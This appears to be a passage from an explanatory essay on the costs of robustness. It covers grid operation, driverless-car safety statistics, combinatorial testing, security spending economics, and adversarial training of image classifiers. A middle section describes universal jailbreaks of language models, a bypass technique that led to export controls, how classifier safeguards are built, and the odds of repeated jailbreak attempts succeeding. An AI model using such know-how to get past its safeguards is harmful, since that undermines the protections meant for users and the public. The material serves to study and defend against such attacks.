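At the same rate, reinforced operation would cost about €840 million a year. If another blackout did €4 billion of damage, a figure chosen only for illustration, the policy would have to prevent one about every five years to pay for itself. That rate is hard to believe over the long term, but the risk was probably much higher while the faults behind the first blackout remained. Ending a temporary measure is difficult. In December 2025 the operator requested a fourth extension of a related set of urgent changes to its voltage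 procedures, according to Spain's official gazette (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). Its parent company, Redeia (2026), later said reinforced operation would continue until the approved measures were in place and it was more certain that everyone was following the rules.

### Where a driverless car may drive

A driverless car's envelope, called its operational design domain, is the set of places, road types, speeds, weather and times of day its makers designed it for. SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses the domain to separate its two highest levels of automation. A level 4 car does all the driving inside a limited domain. If it has a fault or is about to leave the domain, it must reach a safe condition on its own, for example by pulling over. A level 5 car does the same with no designed limits on place, weather or time.

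SAE's standard requires even a level 5 car to manage only the road conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage, so the car may stop and wait during a whiteout or when a road is flooded. The commercial driverless taxis on American streets are level 4. Their makers gave up full generality so that they could start in a few districts, then widened the domain step by step.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes one of these steps. By October 2025, the company said its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but it was still validating them for snow. It then expanded to another type of road. In November 2025 its taxis, already a common sight on some city streets, began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, as the Associated Press' *Waymo Is Officially Hitting the Highway* (2025) reported.

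Waymo adds a city in stages, as it did in San Diego. In July 2026 Quartz (2026) reported that driverless cars would start there, and in Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, with only employees as passengers. In August California's regulator approved a larger service area that included San Diego and Sacramento (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In September Waymo began admitting people who had signed up in San Diego, Denver and Tampa, which brought its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). On 14 October Waymo announced that anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could hail a ride (*From the road*, 2026). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week, including more of San Diego (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of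 robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Operating in snow has taken longer. The company planned to open in Detroit in 2026, and InsideEVs (2025) described the city as the company's first commercial market with regular ice and snow. The 14 cities in September included Denver but not Detroit. Denver opened before its usual snow season, so the opening alone is not evidence that the cars can cope with a Colorado winter.

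A safe stop is harder to guarantee when many cars need one at the same time. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The company later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. So many cars asked at once that answers came slowly, and some cars blocked the road while they waited. As with Spain's power stations, stopping protected each machine but disrupted the system around it.

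### Testing combinations of conditions

Engineers can often design for conditions separately, with a heater for cold and a brighter lamp for darkness. But to prove that the product works, they also have to test it in cold and darkness together. Ten factors with three levels each, such as light, moderate or heavy traffic, give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. At ten minutes per test, testing them all would take about 410 days nonstop. An eleventh factor would triple the testing time, though it might add only one part to the design.

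Researchers at NIST have promoted combinatorial testing, which takes fewer tests than trying every combination of all the factors. It covers every combination of values for any two factors, or any three. For example, three factors with two values each have eight combinations in total, but four tests are enough to cover all the pairs.

| Test | Weather | Time | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | City |
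| 2 | Dry | Night | Freeway |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Freeway |
| 4 | Rain | Night | City |

If the car always fails on wet freeways, test 3 will reveal the fault, but if it fails only on wet freeways at night, all four tests will miss it.

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten three-level factors form 45 pairs, each with nine settings, so there are 405 settings to cover. One test covers 45 of them, so at least nine tests are needed, and 15 well-chosen ones are enough. Covering every setting of every group of three factors takes at least 27 tests, and known designs need fewer than 100. For a fixed group size, the number of tests grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of factors, so doubling the number of factors adds only a few tests.

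The method assumes that a small number of factors, acting together, triggers each fault. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, checked this against records of failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two factors triggered 70% to 97% of the failures, depending on the system. Three or fewer accounted for 89% to 99%, and no failure needed more than six.

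That is good evidence for ordinary software, but it is less convincing for a car that recognises objects with a neural network, because an error might depend on the exact shape, colour and lighting of something in the road. Testers also have to choose the right factors and levels. A test plan for Fukushima with waves of 1, 3 and 6 metres could have covered every combination on its list without including a wave as high as the one that hit the plant. Passing a test once also doesn't show that the system would pass it a million times, which matters when failures are rare and partly random.

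### Proving that failures are rare

Statisticians use the rule of three to bound the failure rate of a system that has never failed. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

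In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the rule of three to driverless cars. US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so showing that driverless cars were no more deadly would take 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

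These distances apply to a set of conditions taken together. If a regulator wanted the same proof for snow alone, and snow made up 2% of a fleet's driving, the fleet would have to drive almost 14 billion miles to collect 275 million in snow. The company could run extra tests in snowy places or leave snow out of the domain for now. After a major software update, miles driven by the older version may not count as evidence for the new one.

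It isn't always clear which deaths to count, either. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo taxi, and killed a person in another car. RAND's benchmark includes every death, whoever was at fault, so strictly counted, this crash would end a failure-free run, even though no driver in the taxi's place could have done much about it.

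Companies have mostly turned to events that happen more often. By the same rule, showing that a car matches the human injury rate takes only about 3.9 million miles without an injury. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), a joint study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, examined insurance claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. The cars had two injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 26, and nine property claims, where human drivers would have had 78. Differences this large make it likely that the cars are safer overall on the roads they had been using. But a car that avoids minor crashes could still make a rare, fatal mistake, so these results don't guarantee fewer deaths. The study also came before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, so it is weak evidence about driving at freeway speeds.

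Simulation can add some of the missing dangerous cases. Scanlon and colleagues (2021), also at Waymo, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from the area around Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining cases, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo car from behind. This is useful evidence about human mistakes such as speeding and running red lights, but crashes that humans caused can't include mistakes that only a machine would make.

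Developers then combine such evidence in a safety case, an argument that divides the claim "this car is safe enough" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Independent auditors have examined Waymo's safety case at the company's request. Auditors can find gaps in the argument, but they can also share the developer's assumptions. The IAEA found that Japanese nuclear organisations before 2011 widely assumed their plants could withstand unlikely natural events, and that this shared assumption discouraged staff from questioning whether they could.

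Regulators hold aircraft makers to an even stricter standard, expecting catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a direct test would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers instead test the parts and calculate the risk for the whole. Suppose two flight computers do the same job, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. Engineers could demonstrate that rate by running 100 units for about four months. If the two computers fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours.

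The calculation depends on independence, which is also hard to prove. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested it in 1986 by having 27 programmers at two universities write separate programs to the same specification, then running all of them on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Without copying one another, the programmers had often made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

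## When an attacker chooses the condition

A program that fails on one input in a billion is reliable enough for most purposes. But if that input gives access to a bank's payment system, a thief who discovers it can send it every time. The rule of three assumes that conditions arise without regard to the system's weaknesses, but an attacker searches for those weaknesses. Defenders therefore can't play down a weakness because it would rarely come up by chance, and a worst-case score is usually a better guide than an average.

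### Ten doors

Suppose a warehouse has ten doors, and each £1,000 the owner spends on a door delays a burglar there by an hour. If the owner spends £10,000 on one door and nothing on the rest, the burglar uses another door and loses no time. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, calls this the weakest-link case and compares it with two others that Jack Hirshleifer also analysed in 1983. In the total-effort case, protection depends on the sum of the efforts, as it would if the burglar had to get through all ten doors in a row. In the best-effort case, which Varian calls "best shot", protection depends only on the largest single effort, as when a city has several walls and the highest one determines how safe it is.

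| | £1,000 on each of ten | £10,000 on one |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 1 hour | 0 hours |
| Total effort | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Best effort | 1 hour | 10 hours |

In the weakest-link case, each extra door adds £1,000 to the cost of delaying a burglar by an hour, so securing a hundred doors costs a hundred times as much as securing one. The owner doesn't get the saving that comes when independent errors partly cancel, because burglars don't choose doors at random.

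If ten tenants share the building and each looks after one door, the type of protection also affects how much they spend. Suppose the yearly chance of a burglary is e^(−x) when the doors delay a burglar by x hours. A burglary costs each tenant £10,000, and an hour's delay at one door costs £1,000 a year. A tenant gains from more protection until 10,000 e^(−x) falls to 1,000, at x = ln 10, or about 2.3 hours.

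| | Delay the tenants choose | Delay that is best for the group | Cost of the group's best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 2.3 hours (10% risk) | 4.6 hours (1% risk) | £4,600 |
| Weakest link | 2.3 hours (10% risk) | 2.3 hours (10% risk) | £23,000 |

Where efforts add up, the tenants buy too little because each ignores the benefit to the other nine. In the weakest-link case they buy the right amount, since an hour's delay benefits all ten but also costs the group ten times what it costs one tenant. Even so, when spending is at the level best for the group, tenants in the weakest-link building spend five times as much as those in the other building and face ten times the risk.

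The tenants may do much worse than this. If each expects the others to leave their doors unlocked, nobody has a reason to buy a lock. If one tenant has to pay £5,000 for each hour of delay, that tenant will stop at 0.7 hours. The other nine gain nothing by going further, so the yearly risk rises to 50%. Varian shows that when costs differ, a weakest-link system tends to become less reliable as more people join, because it is more likely to include someone with very high costs. He recommends a legal standard of care for such systems, under which anyone who falls below it pays for other people's losses.

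Varian also considers a contest in which an attacker's effort cancels out a defender's. If, relative to what is at stake, defending costs less than attacking, the defender spends just enough to make the attacker give up. Otherwise the defender has to spend as much as possible and the attacks continue. Making attacks more expensive can therefore be worthwhile even when the defender can't make them impossible.

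### How much to spend on security

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb gave the best-known answer for computer security in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). They consider a company that would lose L in a breach. The chance of a breach is v if the company spends nothing and S(z) if it spends z. Each extra pound reduces the chance by less than the one before. The company's expected net benefit is

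[v − S(z)]L − z,

which is largest when

−S′(z*) L = 1.

At the best level of spending, z*, the last pound prevents exactly one pound of expected loss, as in van Dantzig's rule for dikes. Gordon and Loeb's surprising result was that, for two broad classes of breach function, z* is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. The two classes are

S(z) = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1, and

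S(z) = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0.

For the first class, solving the condition for z* and choosing α to maximize z*/vL gives a maximum share of (β/(β + 1))^(β+1). This is 25% when β is 1 and 30% when β is 2, and approaches 37% as β grows. The second class can be rewritten as v e^(−kz), where k = α ln(1/v), so it has the same shape as van Dantzig's flood curve. With m = kvL, the best share is ln(m)/m, which peaks at 1/e (about 37%) when m = e. In the original dike example, m is 57.5, so the best dike costs 7% of the expected loss without it.

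*IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule* (Yuliy Baryshnikov, 2012) extended the result to breach functions whose logarithm is convex, meaning that each extra pound spent removes at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the pound before. The bound has a short proof in three steps.

1. A convex curve lies on or above its tangents. Comparing ln S at zero spending with its tangent at z* gives ln v ≥ ln S(z*) − z* S′(z*)/S(z*).
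2. At the best level of spending, −S′(z*) = 1/L. If y stands for z*/(L S(z*)), step 1 becomes v ≥ S(z*) e^y.
3. Since z* = y L S(z*), it is at most y e^(−y) vL. The largest possible value of y e^(−y) is 1/e, at y = 1.

The model also implies that the most vulnerable asset isn't always the one to protect. Suppose a breach would cost £1 million and the second formula applies, with z in millions of pounds and α = 20. If the initial chance of a breach is 50%, the company should spend about £140,000, and if it is 90%, about £304,000. At 95% it should spend nothing, because each pound spent would reduce the expected loss by less than a pound.

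Gordon and Loeb had asked whether 37% was a limit for every breach function that met their assumptions. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a counterexample, a function that justified spending up to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed the assumptions slightly, the share could approach 100%. In the same year Kjell Hausken described other classes of breach function without the 37% limit, including some in which early spending achieves little and later spending achieves much more.

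For example, suppose the expected loss is £1 million and spending £z million leaves a share (1 − z)² of the risk. The best choice is to spend £500,000, which reduces the expected loss to £250,000. The proof fails here because each extra pound removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the one before.

Weakest-link protection can justify spending even further above the 37% ceiling. Suppose a warehouse with ten doors expects to lose £100,000 a year to burglars who always find an unprotected door, and making each door completely secure costs £9,000. Protection prevents no losses until all ten doors are secure, so the owner should spend £90,000, or 90% of the expected loss. A security manager who kept to the 37% ceiling would spend £36,000 on four doors and prevent none of the loss.

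### What classifiers cost

The developer of a language model has to defend against any wording an attacker might try. A jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests. A common defence is to add classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Classifiers take computing power and sometimes block harmless requests too.

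*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured both costs. The researchers trained classifiers using a written list of rules, or constitution, about what to allow and block. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In a random sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

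A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a version with two stages. The first uses very little compute and monitors every exchange by applying a simple formula to the model's internal activity. The second, a classifier built from a small Claude model, checks more thoroughly. Like reserving expensive AI systems for dangerous tasks, this keeps average compute down if few exchanges need the second stage.

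The new system's computing overhead was 3.5% of its predecessor's. If the predecessor added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, the new one adds less than 1%. It refused 0.05% of real queries, or one in 2,000, including any harmful ones. Testers found no universal jailbreak that made the model answer all eight target questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Better design therefore reduced both computing overhead and refusals without an obvious loss of protection, much as pump D lowered the price for the water company.

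Covering more subjects still meant blocking more requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model could seriously help hackers and people developing biological weapons. Its earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow range of questions about such weapons, but the new ones covered most of biology and chemistry, a wide range of hacking tasks, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, a much larger share than one query in 2,000, although a session can contain many queries.

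Anthropic made the blocking broad on purpose. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that harmless and dangerous biology can look very similar. Researchers who make a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the germ it protects against. Anthropic therefore also blocked questions that were very likely harmless, as a safety margin, rather than delay the release by weeks or months to narrow the classifier first. By August it had rewritten the rules with the help of outside experts and retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

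Later versions blocked fewer requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported fewer biology and cybersecurity interventions with Fable 5.1 in September. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2, which followed in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before. These figures count every block, so they don't show how many of the blocked requests were harmless.

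A single weakness can still matter more than these averages. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for flaws, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. But the US government soon imposed export controls because of one technique for bypassing the safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the company restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

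Blocking 99% of attempts would be excellent protection against an accident, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can close an account that keeps making them. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it could detect them before anyone used them widely. To help detect them, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, which reduces its business customers' privacy.

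### Larger models and longer reasoning

Making a model larger does little by itself to make it robust. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a 2024 study from the research group FAR.AI, tested small language models on tasks such as recognising spam. The larger models resisted attacks better on average, but chance differences in training could have a bigger effect than doubling a model's size, and sometimes a bigger effect than increasing it tenfold.

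Size helped much more once the researchers trained the models on attacked examples. They started with 2,000 ordinary examples and added 200 attacked ones in each round. Larger models learned to resist in fewer rounds and ended up more robust. On film reviews, after ten rounds, a stronger version of the attack used in training succeeded less than 20% of the time against the larger models and about 50% of the time against the smaller ones. But each round takes more computing for a larger model, so a smaller one might be just as robust with the same computing budget. The models had at most about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have now.

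Another option is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments at OpenAI in which longer reasoning reduced the success of many text-based attacks almost to zero. It helped much less against images altered to mislead the model. The success rate of these attacks fell from 46% to 39% with the most reasoning tested.

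McDonald and colleagues think a model can use extra reasoning only if it already understands the attacked input reasonably well. They compared three models that read images and text and had received different amounts of training on attacked data. On attacked images, the models averaged 1, 20 and 62 out of 100. They then told each model to ignore misleading text in an image and measured how hard it was to make the model repeat that text. The instruction greatly helped the most robust model, made little difference to the middle one, and left the weakest no safer. In another test, longer reasoning barely helped a 20-billion-parameter model until the researchers made its image-processing part more robust.

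Reasoning therefore seems to add to the protection from training, but can't replace it. A developer pays for robust training once, but pays for longer reasoning on every request that uses it, including harmless ones.

### One model for two groups of users

Anthropic also reduced the drawbacks of its safeguards by varying them between users. In November 2026 it released one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. Both cost $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens.

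Knowing who is asking can settle cases that the wording of a request leaves unclear. Suppose that among people who ask for code to test a software flaw, one in 100 members of the public intends harm, compared with one in 10,000 people at approved security firms. If helping an attacker does 1,000 times as much harm as helping a defender does good, the developer should refuse the public and help the firms. A single rule for both groups would either block useful work or help too many attackers.

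The split matters most to people whose work resembles an attack. Pogorelec reports that in a test on 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards turned off. Fable passes blocked cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, so the gap is probably larger for a security researcher without access to Mythos. Independent researchers and students may find it hard to get approval, in which case safeguards meant for other people continue to limit their work.

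Anthropic can also limit what each group receives. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it planned to remove the biology safeguards for approved biologists but keep the cybersecurity ones. Business customers outside the cybersecurity programme don't have general access to Mythos 5.2, but they can now use it through a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone has fixed them.

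Approving more organisations spreads the benefit but brings back the problem of the ten doors, since an attacker needs to steal an account or recruit an employee at only one organisation. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance of such a breach each year, the yearly chance of at least one breach would be about 10% with ten organisations and 95% with 300. To keep the total risk at 10% with 300 organisations, each would have to reduce its yearly chance to about one in 2,850.

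## What robustness costs image classifiers

The trade-offs of protecting against an attacker are easier to measure for image classifiers than for most systems, because anyone can run the same attacks on the same public collections of pictures. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. In a picture, it may be too faint for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a classifier in the ordinary way. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures it labelled correctly, was 95.7%. After an attack that changed each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, it labelled none of the pictures correctly.

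The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. To define the uncertainty set, researchers limit the size of the perturbation, usually with one of three norms:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
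- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

Suppose the colour values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker changes every one of them by 0.03. The ℓ∞ norm of this change is 0.03, the ℓ2 norm is about 1.7 and the ℓ1 norm is about 92. If the attacker instead changes one value from 0 to 1, all three norms are 1. A limit of 0.03 on the ℓ∞ norm therefore allows a faint change to every value but no large change to any, while a limit of 12 on the ℓ1 norm allows large changes to a few values but not a change of 0.03 to all of them.

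### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked pictures. They look for the weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts, that solve

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ in S of loss(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a training picture, yᵢ is its correct label, and S is the set of allowed perturbations δ. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. With an ℓ∞ limit, they proceed as follows.

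1. For each colour value, calculate whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error.
2. Move every value a small step in the harmful direction, then undo any movement beyond the limit.
3. Repeat this, typically ten times.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the model's error on the altered picture.

Later attacks broke many early defences but not adversarial training, as Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. With a ten-step attack, adversarial training requires about nine times as much computation per training step, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It also lowers clean accuracy. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiment, clean accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.0%, while robust accuracy, the share of attacked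 pictures that the model labels correctly, rose from 0% to 71.0%.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues gave the best-known explanation for this loss in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). In their data model, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

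Suppose a classifier must tell cats (+1) from dogs (−1). The strong feature is ear shape, which matches the correct label 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak features, with η = 0.03.

1. Each weak feature alone identifies the animal about 51% of the time.
2. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its mean of 0.03 is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.
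3. The most accurate classifier also gives the ears some weight, which brings it to 99.95%, but it relies mainly on the weak features.
4. An attacker who shifts every measurement by 0.06 turns a cat's weak average of 0.03 into a dog's −0.03. The accuracy of the most accurate classifier falls to 0.6%.
5. A shift of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the ears still scores 95%.

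No classifier can avoid this conflict. Only 5% of unaltered dogs have a cat's ears and a dog's weak features, but 95% of cats do after the attack. Labeling such animals as cats gets those dogs wrong and those cats right, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
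| 97% | 57% |
| 95% | 95% |

Full protection lowers clean accuracy by about five points because the ears indicate the wrong class 5% of the time. If they did so only 0.5% of the time, the loss would be about half a point. The loss therefore shrinks as the features an attacker can't flip become more informative.

### Whether photographs contain the same conflict

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They measured the distances between classes in four image collections. In CIFAR-10, even the closest two pictures from different classes differ by about 0.21 in at least one colour value, while a standard attack may change each value by only 0.031. An attacked picture therefore stays at least 0.18 away from every picture of another class. If the same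 gap exists between all possible pictures of the classes, a classifier that gave each attacked picture the class of the nearest original would never be wrong.

On this view, the lost accuracy comes from training methods. Yang and colleagues recommended methods that make a model's output change slowly around each picture, together with techniques that help it do well on new pictures. One such technique, dropout, switches off random parts of the network during training.

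However, distances between recorded pictures are weak evidence for this. Among 50,000 cats and dogs from the example above, even the most similar cat and dog would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one measurement. That is far more than the attacker's 0.06, yet no classifier in that example can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Human vision is better evidence, because people can recognise most attacked photographs as well as unaltered ones.

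### More data

Even if a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, a developer may need many more training examples to find it. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for data in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud around its own centre.

Suppose each picture has 10,000 pixels. In one class, each pixel has a typical brightness of +1 or −1, and in the other class the signs are reversed. Each pixel also has random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A program could store one labelled picture as a template and label new pictures by whether they look more like the template or its negative. It would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But the template contains far more noise than pattern, and an attacker can exploit that noise by shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that favours the wrong label. Shifts of 0.5 would make the program wrong almost every time.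 If the program instead averaged ten labelled pictures to make its template, the template would have about two-thirds less noise, and the program would label about 99.5% of attacked pictures correctly.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that a gap of this kind remains whatever learning method the developer uses. When pictures are about as noisy as they can be while still allowing good clean accuracy from one example, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with √d, where d is the number of pixels, so four times as many pixels would require about twice as many examples. Other researchers later extended the result from the ℓ∞ norm to other norms, as Wu, Huang and Zhang note in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2023).

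In practice, too, robust classifiers need a lot of data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, but Bartoldson and colleagues trained their most robust model on 500 million samples, seven-eighths of which came from an image generator.

### More parameters

Robustness may also require a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure a model's smoothness by its Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of distance between two inputs. If L is 1, an attacker must move a picture by at least 1 to lower the model's score from 1 to 0. If L is 50, a move of 0.02 may be enough. They proved that a model with p parameters that closely fits n training examples with d dimensions must have an L of at least about

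√(nd/p).

A model needs roughly n parameters to fit n examples, and about d times as many to fit them smoothly, where d is the number of dimensions in each example. Ignoring constant factors, a model would need about 50,000 parameters to fit 50,000 pictures with 3,072 dimensions each, and about 154 million to fit them smoothly.

| Parameters | Smallest possible L |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 5 million | 5.5 |
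| 154 million | 1 |

The proof has three main steps.

1. Take one fixed function and give the n examples random labels of +1 or −1. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function has nearly the same value for almost all inputs, a property related to isoperimetry. The chance that this function fits all the labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).
2. A model with p parameters of limited size can represent only about e^p meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.
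3. The chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L².

The law applies only if the labels contain some noise and the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow, so that it has partly memorised the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that developers might avoid the requirement by stopping training before this happens. Training a large model and then compressing it into a small one doesn't avoid it.

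Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with experiments on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law would require 47 million parameters if all 784 pixels counted as dimensions. But the pixels in a digit are closely related, and with 15 to 150 effective dimensions the law would require roughly 1 to 10 million. A similar estimate for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust models of the time had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative. Different choices of effective dimension could make the law fit a wide range of results.

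Wu and colleagues proved a weaker requirement for every distribution of data within a bounded space, that L must be at least about √(n/p). This requirement doesn't rule out a smooth fit once p is of order n. It also doesn't prove that n parameters are enough, and Bubeck and Sellke's stricter requirement still holds for the distributions they studied.

Wu and colleagues also found that L must be at least of order n^(1/d), however many parameters the model has. With enough noisy examples in a bounded space, some very similar inputs will have different labels, so a model that fits them all has to change steeply. Ignoring constants, 500 million examples give a lower bound of about 7.4 with 10 dimensions but only 1.007 with 3,072, so the bound matters mainly for data with few dimensions.

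Both laws concern the fit to training data, but users care about new pictures. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that a smooth model that memorises noise can look more robust in training than it is. Suppose noise alone causes an average squared error of 0.04 on new data, the model's average squared error on training data is 0.01, and an attack can move its output by at most 0.05. Its error on attacked training data is then at most (√0.01 + 0.05)², or 0.0225, but its error on attacked new data is at least 0.04.

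### More computing, and pictures that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of CIFAR-10-style data, then fitted formulas that predict robustness from both. Their best model reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale (an ℓ∞ limit). The previous best accuracy under such attacks was about 71%.

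Some of the earlier compute had been wasted. A model with 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, about one point higher than a previous record-holder with 267 million parameters and the same training budget. The earlier model was too large and was trained on too little data. Adding parameters therefore isn't always the best use of a budget. This doesn't contradict the law of robustness, which covers only models that memorise noise.

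Further gains in robust accuracy require far more computation. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the largest training run in the study. That would keep 25,000 of the leading processors of the time running for roughly 3,000 years.

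To find out why accuracy would level off, three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best model got wrong. They judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. For about 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. The rest were mostly too ambiguous to label. If people could recognise all the attacked pictures that the model got right, their average accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted limit.

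Three colleagues are a small sample, and they had to choose a rule for what counts as valid. But the result suggests that part of the apparent loss of accuracy comes from an uncertainty set that is too large, because some permitted changes alter the correct answer. A classifier that kept the original label after such a change would disagree with what people see. Without the invalid pictures, the best model's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

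### Two kinds of perturbation

Protection against one kind of perturbation can conflict with protection against another. In the cat-and-dog example, suppose a second attacker can change the measurements by a total of at most 2 (an ℓ1 limit). This attacker could flip the ear measurement from +1 to −1, but would barely change the sum of the weak features, which is about 300.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Every measurement shifts by up to 0.06 | Total change of up to 2 |
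|---|---|---|---|
| Ears only | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Each classifier resists one attack and fails against the other. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier in this data model has better than chance accuracy when averaged over the two attacks.

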